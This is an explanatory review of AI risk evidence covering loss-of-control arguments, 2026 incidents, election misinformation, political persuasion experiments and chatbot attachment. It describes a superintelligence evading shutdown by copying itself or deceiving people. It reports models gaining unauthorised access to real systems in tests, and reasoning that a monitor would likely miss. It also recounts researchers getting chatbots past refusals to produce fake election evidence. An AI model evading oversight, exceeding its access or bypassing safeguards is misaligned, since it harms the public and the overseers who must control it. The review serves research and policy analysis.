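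Richards and colleagues make the strongest case that physical limits make it hard for AI systems to escape human control. AI systems depend on people for electricity, raw materials, chips and networks. To operate without humans, they would need automated mines, ships, power stations and chip factories, and the supply chains that connect them. Robotics is unlikely to advance as quickly as software, because a factory can't be copied almost instantly the way a program can. Species have driven others to extinction by competing for resources, hunting them or changing their environment, and Richards and colleagues argue that AI can't do any of these today. They also reject the idea that more intelligent species naturally wipe out less intelligent ones. For example, the spread of plants in the Late Devonian probably contributed to a mass extinction, and many of the animals that died out were presumably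 more intelligent than plants.

Swoboda and colleagues reply that a superintelligence could get people to do the physical work. It could make money on financial markets, persuade or deceive people, and break into the systems it needed. Much of this follows from defining superintelligence as something that greatly exceeds human ability in virtually every domain, including persuasion and planning. The definition doesn't establish whether anyone will build one, or how quickly its advantages in thinking would give it power over the physical world.

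AI systems' physical dependence on people is a good reason to doubt a sudden extinction, but a much weaker reason to expect people to stay in charge. Richards and colleagues infer that a superintelligence would try to preserve humanity because it needed us, but a dictator also needs farmers and engineers and does not let them run the country. People might also end the dependence themselves. In one of Baum's scenarios, they gradually hand over decisions to AI until the systems can run the economy and its infrastructure without human help.

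### Would people notice and stop it?

The Checkpoints for Intervention Argument, as Swoboda and colleagues call it, grants that a superintelligence could have dangerous goals but holds that people would have many chances to prevent a disaster. For a disaster to happen, people would first have to decide to build the superintelligence, then give up control over the resources it needed, automate the economy and give it access to weapons, and they could switch it off at any point. The psychologist Steven Pinker's short version is that if a doomsday computer would be dangerous, we shouldn't build one. Eric Schmidt, formerly Google's chief executive, asked in 2016 whether people wouldn't notice what was happening and turn the computers off. By 2023 Schmidt was warning of existential danger from AI, though mainly through malicious use.

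Swoboda and colleagues think the later checkpoints are the weakest. A superintelligence could anticipate a shutdown, copy itself elsewhere, or become so entangled with power grids and banks that switching it off would cause chaos. The decision whether to build it is a more promising checkpoint, but people would have to recognise a dangerous system in advance, and new abilities have often surprised developers. They would also have to agree not to create it, and no leading laboratory joined the six-month pause that the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, called for in 2023.

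Incidents in 2026 show that people do notice when AI systems misbehave, but often late. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its models gained unauthorised access to real systems during tests that a partner had accidentally connected to the internet. The company found three of them by searching about 141,000 transcripts. The search missed the fourth, which happened in January and which the company discovered only in August. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged, and found no other cases as serious. This search was thorough, but it took place after the incidents and relied on an AI model to check the conduct of AI models.

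Bad reasoning by a model can also make detection harder. Monitoring software often reads the reasoning a model writes before it acts. If that reasoning describes a real target as simulated, the action may look harmless. Järviniemi and colleagues cite Anthropic's conclusion that, for this reason, its monitor would probably not have flagged one incident.

A checkpoint also works only if people agree that they have reached it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed a low catastrophic risk, but thought they might already have crossed its early-warning threshold. Such disputes may become more common, since *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder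 to measure. Testing whether a model will misbehave when it has the chance is harder still, and AISI describes such tests as nascent.

There are also reasons for hope. AISI and Anthropic published what went wrong and tightened their testing. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the pilot for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which assessed the danger from misaligned agents working inside those companies. The checkpoints argument is right that people could stop, but whether they would depends on warning signs that they can all recognise and on companies that are willing to lose ground to competitors.

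### Would it be enough to fix human failings?

Another objection, which Swoboda and colleagues call the Argument from Human Frailty, is that AI poses an existential risk only in combination with human failings such as recklessness, greed, ignorance and weak regulation. On this view, we can reduce the risk by reducing those failings, which we have good reason to do anyway, so there is little need to spend much on scenarios of AI takeover.

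This is sensible advice about many risks, but the conclusion goes too far. We might need to study takeover scenarios to find out which failings matter most. A company that wants to avoid delegating too much to AI, for instance, has to know how much is too much. Human failings also may not always be necessary. Separate groups of researchers could each act responsibly and still produce something dangerous when others combined their results. Counting the failure to foresee this as a human failing would rescue the first premise only by stretching the term. If every technological accident counts as a human failing, the premise is true by definition and no longer offers any guidance. And some failings may be impossible to cure in time. Swoboda and colleagues point out that leading experts disagree so sharply about AI risk that at least one side must be fundamentally wrong.

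### Deliberate misuse

The second route to catastrophe is the deliberate use of AI to make biological or chemical weapons. Swoboda and colleagues mention an experiment in which a repurposed drug-discovery system generated thousands of potential chemical warfare agents. Language models could also give many more people access to expert knowledge, and the falling cost of gene synthesis makes that knowledge easier to act on. The risk depends on how much practical help the system provides, how many people would want to cause mass death, and how well everyone else can stop them. It does not require the disputed premises about training and resistance to correction, because the system may do exactly what its user asks. Good safeguards against misuse might not help prevent a loss of control, and a perfectly obedient system would make misuse easier.

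### How likely the whole argument is

The argument succeeds only if all five premises are true, so its probability is the product of theirs, with each one estimated on the assumption that the earlier ones hold. Someone who gives every premise a 90 per cent chance should put the chance of losing control in this way at 0.9⁵, or about 59 per cent, while someone who gives each a 50 per cent chance should put it at about 3 per cent. Moderate disagreements about the premises can therefore produce a very large disagreement about the conclusion. Baum's simplified model similarly multiplies the probability that AI systems could take over by the probability that they would have dangerous goals. Neither calculation covers every danger, because a gradual handover or deliberate misuse could lead to disaster even if some of the premises were false.

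In late 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. It asked some of them for the probability that future advances in AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and the median answer was 5 per cent. It asked others for the probability that human inability to control advanced AI would cause the same outcome, and the median was 10 per cent. The second figure should be no higher than the first, since losing control is only one of the ways in which AI could cause the outcome, so the wording evidently affected the answers. The survey shows that many researchers took the possibility seriously well before the incidents of 2026, but the answers are too unstable to establish whether the true figure is closer to 1 per cent or 20.

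## How language models spread false information and change beliefs

Researchers know far more about false information than about extinction, because the models that produce it already exist and people use them every day. Misinformation is false or misleading information, whether or not anyone intends to deceive. Language models contribute to it by four routes:

1. A model makes a mistake of its own.
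2. A person uses a model to produce falsehoods.
3. Somebody puts a falsehood online and a chatbot repeats it.
4. A model changes people's minds in conversation, sometimes with false claims.

A remedy for one route may do nothing for another. For example, a more accurate model would make fewer mistakes, but a liar could still use it to write a convincing fake. Much of the recent evidence comes from the US midterm elections of November 2026, which produced examples of all four routes.

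### Why models make things up

A hallucination is a false statement that a model produces fluently when nobody has asked it to deceive. The problem begins in pre-training. Thousands of texts mention that Paris is the capital of France, but perhaps only one gives the birthday of a little-known chemist. The model has learned that a date follows the words "She was born on" and which dates are plausible, but it has almost no information about which one is right. It produces one anyway, in a sentence that sounds as confident as one about Paris.

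*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, explains mathematically why language models produce false statements. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the researchers expect a pre-trained model to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong.

Post-training could teach the model to admit that it doesn't know. Kalai and colleagues argue that it often does the opposite, because most tests of language models give a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Imagine a test with 100 questions and two models that each know 60 of the answers. On the other 40 questions, each would have a one-in-four chance of guessing correctly. One model always guesses, and the other admits ignorance:

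Guesser: 60 + 10 = 70 points, with 30 false answers

Honest model: 60 points, with no false answers

Developers who want a high score will prefer the guesser. If each wrong answer cost a point, the guesser would drop to 40 and the honest model would win. More generally, if a model has a probability p of being right and loses k points for being wrong, its expected score from guessing is

p − k(1 − p)

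This is above zero only when p is greater than k/(1 + k). With no penalty, any guess is worth making. With a penalty of one point, the model should answer only when it is more than 50 per cent likely to be right, and with a penalty of three points, only when it is more than 75 per cent likely.

Human raters can create the same incentive, much as they encourage sycophancy. A precise date looks more helpful than an admission of ignorance, unless the rater checks it.

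Better scoring wouldn't remove every hallucination. A model can withhold its unreliable guesses only if it can estimate how reliable they are, which is one reason researchers look for signs of falsehood in models' activations. A heavy penalty for wrong answers could also make a model refuse questions it would usually have answered correctly.

### How often chatbots mislead voters

Elections are a useful test of accuracy because the correct answers are public. *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, The Washington Post, 2026) analysed more than 3,000 guides that six popular chatbots wrote for addresses in every US county. ChatGPT listed a Senate race in Missouri that didn't exist, and Claude presented candidates for two state offices in Wyoming as rivals for the US Senate.

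The chatbots' voter guides left out the voter's congressional district 48 per cent of the time. When they did name a district, it was wrong 22 per cent of the time, so about 11 per cent of all guides named a wrong district (0.52 × 0.22). *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit* (Wilkins, 2026) reports the 48 per cent as an error rate, but a guide that leaves out the district is incomplete rather than false. Claude and Alexa+ did worst, naming wrong districts for more than one address in five. ChatGPT, Google's AI Mode and Perplexity named the fewest wrong districts, but only because they usually didn't name one.

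Some of the mistakes came from the web. ChatGPT put an address in Burke County, Georgia, in the wrong district because it relied on a small website that labels much of its content as AI-generated. The site's owner, who described himself as "just a guy with a laptop", was surprised that ChatGPT had cited it. ChatGPT had repeated another AI system's error, though nobody had tried to deceive anyone.

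Chatbots do better on general questions. Princeton researcher Kevin Greene found that 92 to 95 per cent of their answers about when, where and how to vote, and who is eligible, were accurate. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) reports this result and adds that accuracy was lower in Spanish than in English or Chinese. Even a 5 per cent error rate matters if a mistake makes somebody miss a deadline. The States United Democracy Center examined nearly 1,000 AI answers from late 2025 and early 2026 and found that fewer than half directed voters to their state's official election website, where they could have checked the information.

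Surveys give different estimates of how many voters consult chatbots about elections. Schaul and Duncan cite one in which two in five Americans said they had used AI to look up election information. According to Bode and Groome, the Pew Research Center found in October that only 8 per cent of US adults had used a chatbot for information about the 2026 election. That is still around 20 million people. The surveys asked different questions, and Pew's is more relevant to the midterms because it asked specifically about that election.

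### Making fakes and failing to spot them

Language models make disinformation (deliberate misinformation) cheaper to produce. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that Iranian operatives had used ChatGPT to invent seven journalists and write almost 100 fake news stories, which they tried to place in small and medium-sized outlets around the world. Some legitimate outlets published the stories (Ahmed, 2026, *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*).

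Domestic campaigns use the same tools openly. The Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, counted 220 AI-generated political ads costing $137 million by 11 October, according to Raw Story's *‘Want some crack?’* (2026). AI-generated ads aren't necessarily false, but Tuquero (2026), in *How James Talarico’s opponents use AI to boost false claims*, found that a conservative nonprofit's AI-generated ads distorted the words and positions of Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the US Senate in Texas.

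Between February and August 2026, researchers at the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute at New York University, tested how easily anyone could use chatbots to make fake evidence of election fraud. Lawrence Norden, who co-wrote the study, describes the procedure in an interview, *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms* (Hendrix, 2026). The researchers first asked for advice on making the content convincing, and every chatbot gave it. They then asked for 100 prompts to paste into any image, video or audio generator. Most chatbots refused, but Grok wrote all 100, with a note that election disinformation was not on its list of forbidden activities.

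With those prompts, every generator the team tried produced convincing fakes, including a person stuffing a stack of ballots into a drop box and a federal memo about millions of ineligible voters. The researchers easily got around some refusals. One version of ChatGPT would make a fake Homeland Security memo only with a label marking it as fictional, but a faster version removed the label on request. Runway, an image and video generator, replaced the ballots in one scene with ordinary mail, but Gemini put the ballots back when the researchers asked.

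The researchers then showed the fakes to chatbots and asked whether the images were real. Most chatbots got this wrong, even about images they had made themselves. Some gave a false history for a picture, describing it as a photograph of a real event. Someone who checked a suspicious image with a chatbot could therefore come away more confident that it was genuine.

A chatbot can't easily recognise images it has made because it doesn't ordinarily keep a record of every image it makes for other people. It has to judge from the picture or read a digital label attached to the file. California's AI Transparency Act has required companies to attach such labels since 2 August. *Chatbots Still Bad at Spotting AI-Generated Images Despite New Law* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that most chatbots weren't checking for the labels when the Brennan Center repeated the test. Norden told Hendrix that Gemini had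 started to read them, and that its answers had become more accurate and less overconfident. This suggests that companies could fix much of the problem fairly easily, at least for images that still carry a label.

The centre also re-ran its requests for fake images on six generators in October. Ahmed and Doyle (2026), in *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever to Create Fake Election*, found real improvement only at OpenAI, whose ChatGPT now answered the requests with cartoons. Gemini had stopped putting a visible watermark on its images, and Meta AI produced a fake executive order that it had refused to make in April.

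### Familiar lies and new ones

The same chatbots were much better at rejecting false claims in words. For this part of the study, the Brennan Center's researchers posed as people who believed that the voting machines were rigged or fraud was widespread, using real election deniers' profiles and posts as a guide. They put the claims to six chatbots and kept arguing when the chatbots disagreed. Every chatbot disputed every conspiracy theory, which surprised Norden, who had expected them to give in out of sycophancy.

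The details were less reliable. Half of the responses contained an inaccuracy or a bad citation, and one in three had a factual error. Claude, for example, correctly explained why bribing a single election worker wouldn't rig an election, but wrongly added that officials count ballots only when party observers are present. Anyone who noticed that mistake might have trusted the rest of the answer less.

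Two other tests had similarly encouraging results. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), from the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies extremism and disinformation, found that no model affirmed misleading election claims more than 4 per cent of the time, though Meta's Muse Spark gave an ambiguous or hedging answer to 22 per cent of them. In NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), reporters asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled, and every chatbot pointed out the false premise.

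New claims that nobody has had time to check are a harder problem than election conspiracy theories or the shelling of the monastery. Election conspiracy theories are old and the web is full of rebuttals, and reporters had already covered the shelling.

### The Talarico video

On 20 October 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, a video appeared on X in which a man claiming to be Talarico's former student falsely accused him of misconduct. More than 850,000 people viewed it in its first day, before X suspended the account that posted it. Lead Stories' *FAKE Video Shows Man Claiming to Be Ex-Student of Democratic Senate Nominee* (2026) reported on 21 October that the former student whose name the video used said he was not the man on screen.

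Hany Farid, an expert on faked media, judged that AI had probably generated the video. Another researcher, Darren Linvill, traced it to accounts that had earlier shared material from Storm-1516, a Russian network that spread similar clips about Kamala Harris and Tim Walz in 2024. Russia has previously denied interfering in US elections. According to MPR News' *Disinformation videos, likely from Russia, are exploiting real people* (2026), copies were still online a week later, some with hundreds of shares.

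The morning after the video appeared, NewsGuard, a company that monitors online falsehoods, asked several AI tools whether anyone had accused Talarico of abuse. Microsoft's Copilot, Google's Gemini and the AI Overview at the top of Google's search results all repeated the false claim, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*. Google and Microsoft had announced safeguards for the midterms a month earlier.

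When a chatbot searches the web, the pages it finds become part of the model's input. If the only pages on a subject repeat a lie, nothing in that input contradicts it. Researchers call this shortage of reliable information a data void. Fact-checkers filled this one within a day or so, but a falsehood released during early voting may not need to last much longer than that. The void doesn't fully explain AI Overview's answer, though. The pages it cited didn't mention the accusation, and an answer that its sources don't support would be faulty on any subject.

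The Global Disinformation Index (GDI), which rates websites for disinformation risk, deliberately tested Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large on data voids, asking about subjects that Kremlin-aligned sites covered and mainstream news outlets did not. GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) reports that on contested subjects both models repeated false or disputed claims from those sites in about 70 per cent of their answers. Decode39's *Claude’s propaganda blind spot* reports that a NewsGuard audit found a rate of 15 per cent for Claude on a set of pro-Kremlin falsehoods.

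These percentages vary so much mainly because the testers chose different questions. They don't measure how likely an ordinary user is to receive propaganda, since few people ask about subjects that no newspaper has covered. They do show that a chatbot can respond well to famous lies and still be easily misled by obscure ones.

It isn't clear whether Storm-1516 meant to influence chatbots or simply benefited from them. The Council on Foreign Relations argues that the chatbots gave the accusation more authority than a social media post could and helped it reach a broader audience. The first claim is plausible, but the second is harder to accept because nobody has published a count of how many people asked a chatbot about Talarico in those hours, while hundreds of thousands saw the video itself. A chatbot could have reduced the damage by telling people who asked that the only source was an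 unverified video.

### Persuasion in conversation

The most thorough evidence on persuasion comes from three experiments in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), published in *Science*. In these experiments, 76,977 British adults talked to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political opinion from 0 to 100, discussed it with a model instructed to persuade them, and rated it again. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. The effects below are the differences, in points on the 100-point scale, between these participants' final ratings and those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

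The average effect was 9.4 points. Talking to a model was 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive than reading a 200-word message that a model had written. When the researchers contacted some participants again a month later, 36 to 42 per cent of the original effect remained.

Hackenburg and colleagues tested several ways of giving models personal information, such as the participant's initial opinion, age and party, so that they could tailor their arguments to each person. This tailoring, which many people had feared, added only 0.4 points on average. Post-training and prompting mattered much more, raising persuasiveness by as much as 51 and 27 per cent respectively.

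The most effective post-training method used a second program, similar to a preference model, trained on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn the language model wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the second program picked the one it predicted would be most persuasive. This raised the effect of a small, freely available Llama model from about 6 points to 9, making it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A group with little money could therefore build a persuasive chatbot without going through a company that might refuse to help.

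Of eight prompts based on different theories of persuasion, the most effective simply told the model to provide facts and evidence. Prompts to tell stories or appeal to a person's moral values worked less well. Models were more persuasive when they made more checkable claims, by about 0.3 points for each additional claim.

Hackenburg and colleagues then checked 466,769 of these claims, using a language model with web search whose ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers. They rated 81 per cent as accurate overall, but changes that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate:

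| Change | Effect on persuasion | Effect on share of accurate claims |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt asking for facts and evidence | +2.3 points over a basic prompt | 10 to 16 points lower in the most persuasive models |
| Program that picks the most persuasive reply (open models) | +2.3 points | −2.2 points |
| Training on successful conversations (same open models) | No clear effect | +4.9 points |
| March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of August 2024 version | +3.5 points | −12.5 points |
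| Ten times as much computing power in pre-training | +1.6 points | Higher in models with the same post-training |

The most persuasive combination of methods moved people by an estimated 15.9 points, or 26.5 points among those who initially disagreed. Models in this condition made about 22 claims per conversation, and 30 per cent of those claims were inaccurate. That is six or seven inaccurate claims per conversation, compared with about one in the average condition.

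The false claims may not be what persuaded people, though. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. A plausible explanation is that a model instructed to supply many facts runs out of accurate ones and starts guessing, as models do on tests. Rewarding a chatbot for persuasion alone may be enough to make it dishonest, even if nobody intends that.

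A companion study in *Nature* looked at voters' views of candidates instead of issues. The researchers randomly assigned more than 2,000 participants to a chatbot that favoured either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports that about six minutes with the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris. This figure is a change in their average rating, not the percentage who switched sides. The effect was larger than that of video or television ads (404 Media's *Scientists Are Increasingly Worried AI Will Sway Elections*).

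Campaigns have started to use chatbots to talk with voters. *Political Campaigns Are Using Generative AI for Conversations with Voters* (Bayar, 2026) warns that a chatbot may give voters false information or make promises that the campaign doesn't endorse. General-purpose chatbots can influence voters too. Some recommended candidates before the midterms, according to *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026).

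The people in both experiments had agreed to take part, and Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that many people would choose to have a long, demanding political argument with a chatbot in ordinary life. A voter in a real campaign also hears from the other side. The results also matter to the argument about loss of control, because Baum thinks a takeover might require the ability to manipulate people, among other capabilities. But moving someone's opinion of a tax by ten points is much easier than getting an engineer to hand over the controls of a power station.

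### Are the fears overstated?

Some researchers think that many alarming predictions about AI and elections go well beyond the evidence. *Don't Panic Yet* reviews the evidence for common fears one at a time, including the fear that AI will make misinformation higher in quality and more personalized. It suggests that self-serving claims from industry, academia and experts, and the rewards for attracting attention, may have skewed the discussion.

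One reason for doubt is that people don't believe everything they see, and don't always act on what they believe. Suppose one in ten views of the Talarico video came from Texans who were going to vote, one in twenty of those viewers believed it, and one in twenty believers changed their vote:

850,000 × 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.05 ≈ 213 votes

These fractions are invented, and the answer depends heavily on them. Doubling all three would give 1,700 votes, which could decide a very close race but not most others. The people most willing to believe an accusation against a candidate would often never have voted for that candidate.

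The persuasion experiments partly answer this objection, because they measured changes in belief directly. But the researchers recruited people to have the conversations, so the experiments don't show how many people would have them otherwise. The video reached a large audience, but what that audience believed afterwards was not measured. A strong case for a large effect on an election would need good evidence of wide exposure, changed beliefs and changed behaviour.

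Sceptics also argue that demand limits the spread of falsehood. People have only so much time to read, and anyone who wanted to hear that an election was stolen could find plenty of material long before chatbots existed, so a thousand more fake stories won't attract a thousand more readers. This is a good reason not to assume that harm rises in proportion to the number of fakes. The argument is weaker when somebody wants the truth and gets a false answer, like the voters who might have asked which district they lived in. Bode and Groome report that most political questions in two collections of chatbot conversations were of this factual kind.

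Chatbots can also correct false beliefs. *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) found that a short conversation with a model reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory by about 20 per cent on average, and that the effect lasted at least two months. Norden thinks chatbots' polite, even flattering manner may help, because they often praised the supposed election deniers for their patriotism while disagreeing with them. But flattery without disagreement can be dangerous for a user with delusions.

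A low estimate of votes changed would also leave out the harm to people shown in the videos. A former intern of Sherrod Brown, a Senate candidate in Ohio, found her name and picture in another of the suspected Russian videos, attached to an allegation she had never made. This harmed her even if no Ohio voter believed the video, and she told the Associated Press that her reputation was at stake.

### Evidence since the midterms

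Research published in the month since the midterms covers how people used AI, and how accurate it was, more than how it affected the result. Bode and Groome's overview appeared on 19 November, but it draws on work presented a few days before the vote. In that work, political questions made up 5 to 18 per cent of the queries in two collections of chatbot conversations. Election officials told researchers that they worried mainly about inaccurate AI content and the loss of public trust.

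No one has yet reliably estimated how many votes AI-generated falsehoods or chatbot conversations changed, and doing so would be hard even with more time. Nobody randomly assigned Texans to see the Talarico video, so any difference in how viewers and non-viewers voted might only reflect which accounts they already followed. Researchers would need records from X, Google and Microsoft of who saw the claim, and a way to link those records to surveys of how people voted. Without that data, the lack of a measured effect is weak evidence that the effect was small and no evidence that it was large.

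## When attachment to a chatbot becomes harmful

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 2,028 British adults were asked to talk to a warmer or a colder chatbot for a month, and researchers measured how they felt. Before the experiment, a third of them said they had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, and 4 per cent did so every day. Most used a general-purpose chatbot such as ChatGPT, not an app sold as a companion.

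### Attachment, heavy use and dependence

Emotional dependence is reliance on a chatbot for emotional needs that persists or grows while it harms the user or displaces what would help. People can enjoy a chatbot's company, grow fond of it or spend hours a day with it without being dependent. Someone who chats with a fictional detective every evening for fun has a kind of companion. If they would be sad to lose the detective, they are also attached to it, as people often are to a pet or a character in a novel. A novelist who tries out dialogue on a chatbot for six hours a day is a heavy user but may feel nothing for it.

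Attachment counts as dependence only if it harms the user, and that harm is hard to observe. Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Reliance to Overreliance*, looked for it in 114 conversations donated by 110 adult users of the companion services Character.AI and Replika. They define "overreliance" as reliance that becomes compulsive, crowds out other sources of support or weakens a person's autonomy, and they recorded harm separately. They found at least one sign of overreliance in 63.2 per cent of the conversations, but observable harm in only 10.5 per cent. The figure for harm could be too low, since a transcript won't show that a user has stopped going to work unless they mention it. And because the users chose to donate their chats, we can't infer much about users in general from either figure.

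A chatbot can reinforce a delusion, a fixed belief that a person keeps despite conflicting evidence, by agreeing with it and adding detail. This can happen without attachment. For example, a man could become convinced with a chatbot's help that he has overturned modern physics, without being fond of the chatbot. People can also become attached to a chatbot without any delusion about what it is. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026) analysed 3,930 Reddit posts that seemed to come from teenagers, and found that people who knew their companion was artificial still felt guilt, obligation and grief. Reminding users that they are talking to a machine might therefore help with some delusions but do little about dependence.

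### A lonely user who feels better

Suppose Daniel moves to a new city, feels lonely, and starts talking to a chatbot every night. Six months later he is less lonely, but he sees his old friends once a month instead of every week. Is the attachment harmful?

Daniel's attachment to the chatbot is harmful only if he relies on it for something he needs emotionally, the reliance lasts, and he is worse off than he would have been without the chatbot. The last condition is hard to judge because it compares his life with one he hasn't lived. Suppose his loneliness has fallen from 7 to 5 on a ten-point scale. If he would otherwise have joined a climbing club and fallen to 3, the chatbot has left him two points lonelier than he would have been, even though he feels better than he did. If he would have stayed at 7, it has left him two points less lonely. He would give the same answers to a questionnaire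 in either case, and he could sincerely say that the chatbot had helped.

It is similarly unclear why Daniel lost touch with his friends. They may have had children and stopped calling, and the chatbot filled the gap. They may have been bad friends. Or Daniel may have stopped ringing them because talking to the chatbot at eleven at night was easier. The chatbot displaced his friends only in the last case. That displacement could matter before he feels any worse, because a friend can notice that he looks ill and drive him to hospital.

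Some may object that an adult may prefer a chatbot to his friends, and that nobody worries about people who would rather stay in and read. The objection is fair if Daniel would make the same choice again, understanding what he is giving up, and could stop if he wanted to. Namvarpour and colleagues describe an approach that separates frequent from problematic use by looking for negative consequences, loss of control and displacement of activities the person values. So it would help to ask Daniel whether he has tried to cut down and failed, and whether he misses his friends. Without those answers, a doctor who called him dependent because of the hours he spends would be guessing, as would a company that used his better mood as proof that its product is good for him.

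### A month with a warmer or a colder chatbot

Kirk and colleagues could control one part of this problem, the chatbot's relationship-seeking behaviour, by steering Llama-3.1-70B with a vector. They took pairs of replies to the same message, one warm and one cold, and adjusted the vector until adding it made the warm reply more likely and subtracting it made the cold reply more likely.

They then made five versions of the chatbot. With the vector at full strength (λ = +1), it joked, expressed feelings, claimed to have lived experiences and showed a personal interest in the user. At λ = −1 it was cold and formal. The other three versions used λ = +0.5, −0.5 and 0, the last of which left the model unchanged. They chose steering over the easier method of prompting the model to be friendly because participants could have told a prompted model to stop. In tests with simulated users, strongly steered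 models kept their manner when asked to change it, while prompted models often complied.

The researchers randomly assigned each participant one version of the chatbot, with or without memory of earlier conversations, and either emotional topics or debates about UK policy. Participants talked to it for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Of the 2,028 who signed up, 1,996 had at least one conversation and 1,820 finished the study. A separate group of 1,506 people had one session and answered further questions about a month later. The researchers did not randomly assign people between the two studies, so comparing the daily users with this group provides weaker evidence than comparing the daily users with one another.

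The trial distinguishes "liking", the pleasure an experience gives, from "wanting", the urge to have it again. The two usually rise and fall together, but not always. A smoker may badly want the twentieth cigarette of the day and barely enjoy it. Kirk and colleagues measured liking by asking participants after each conversation how likeable and engaging the chatbot was, on scales from 0 to 100. Their main measure of wanting was separation distress, or how strongly participants agreed each week that they felt sad their conversations were over.

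In the first conversation, participants rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones. By the twentieth the advantage was 4 points. Ratings of the warm versions fell by 0.17 points per session and ratings of the cold versions rose by 0.19, which over 19 intervals closes the gap by almost 7 points:

(0.17 + 0.19) × 19 ≈ 6.8

People got tired of the warm chatbots, but slightly more of the change came from people growing to like the cold ones. Participants never found the warm versions more helpful.

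Separation distress, by contrast, rose by about 1.9 points a week across all versions, and a little faster in the warmer ones. It averaged 6 points higher with the warm, relationship-seeking versions. Most of the rise came in the last week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot, and it is normal to feel some sadness when something pleasant ends. But people who had used the warm versions also became more interested in seeking AI companionship in future, by nearly 6 points compared with those who had used the cold ones. Meanwhile, their sense that the chatbot understood them declined.

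As the chatbot became warmer, engagement, attachment and the wish for future companionship rose until about λ = 0.5, then fell. At full strength the chatbot put people off, perhaps because it is unsettling for a machine to claim it had a childhood. Kirk and colleagues also scored 100 models released from 2023 to 2025 and found that newer ones were more relationship-seeking. The median 2025 model behaved like their steered model at λ = 0.28, more than halfway to the level at which attachment peaked.

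The month of conversations had no detectable benefit for psychosocial health. The researchers combined standard questionnaires into one score for emotional health (depression, anxiety and general wellbeing) and another for social health (loneliness and contact with other people). They measured differences in standard deviations, a unit based on how much people typically differ from one another:

| Relationship-seeking versus relationship-avoiding versions | Difference | 95% confidence interval |
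|---|---|---|
| Emotional health | 0.00 | −0.05 to 0.05 |
| Social health | 0.04 | −0.02 to 0.10 |

These intervals are narrow enough to make a large average benefit or harm unlikely. Warm versions improved people's mood right after a conversation by about 2.5 points more than cold ones, but this effect shrank over the month.

The topic of conversation mattered slightly more. People assigned to emotional topics ended with emotional health 0.06 standard deviations lower than those assigned to politics. However, they were no worse off than people who had only one session, while the political group did better. Talking about feelings with a chatbot may therefore have been a missed chance to do something more useful, although this conclusion relies on the comparison with the one-session group, which wasn't randomised.

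Kirk and colleagues also looked at individuals and found that about 23 per cent of participants wanted the chatbot more over the month while liking it less, which they regard as a possible sign of dependency forming. They estimate that one more person would show this pattern for every 23 people given a relationship-seeking chatbot instead of a relationship-avoiding one, or for every 11 if the relationship-seeking chatbot also discussed emotional topics. This is worrying for products with hundreds of millions of users. But the pattern consists only of rising sadness and falling enjoyment over four weeks. It does not include loss of control or damage to anyone's health or friendships, so it falls short of emotional dependence as defined above.

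The trial has other limits. The researchers paid the volunteers £12 an hour, with bonuses for completing weeks, so their daily participation is weak evidence that anyone felt compelled to return. Conversations lasted ten minutes, whereas some people talk to a companion chatbot for half the night. The researchers tested one model, far smaller than the leading ones, on ordinary adults over a month. A study like this could miss serious harm to a few vulnerable people, or benefits that appear only among the very lonely.

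### Why heavy users do worse

In everyday life, people choose how much to use a chatbot, and heavy users tend to be worse off. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu et al., 2025) provides the best-known evidence. It reports a four-week trial by researchers at MIT and OpenAI with 981 participants and more than 300,000 messages. They randomly assigned people to use text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to have personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. They then measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence and problematic use of the chatbot.

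None of the assigned conditions had a significant effect. The first version of *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* reported some differences between them, but the revised summary does not. It still reports that participants who chose to use the chatbot more had consistently worse outcomes, whichever condition they were in.

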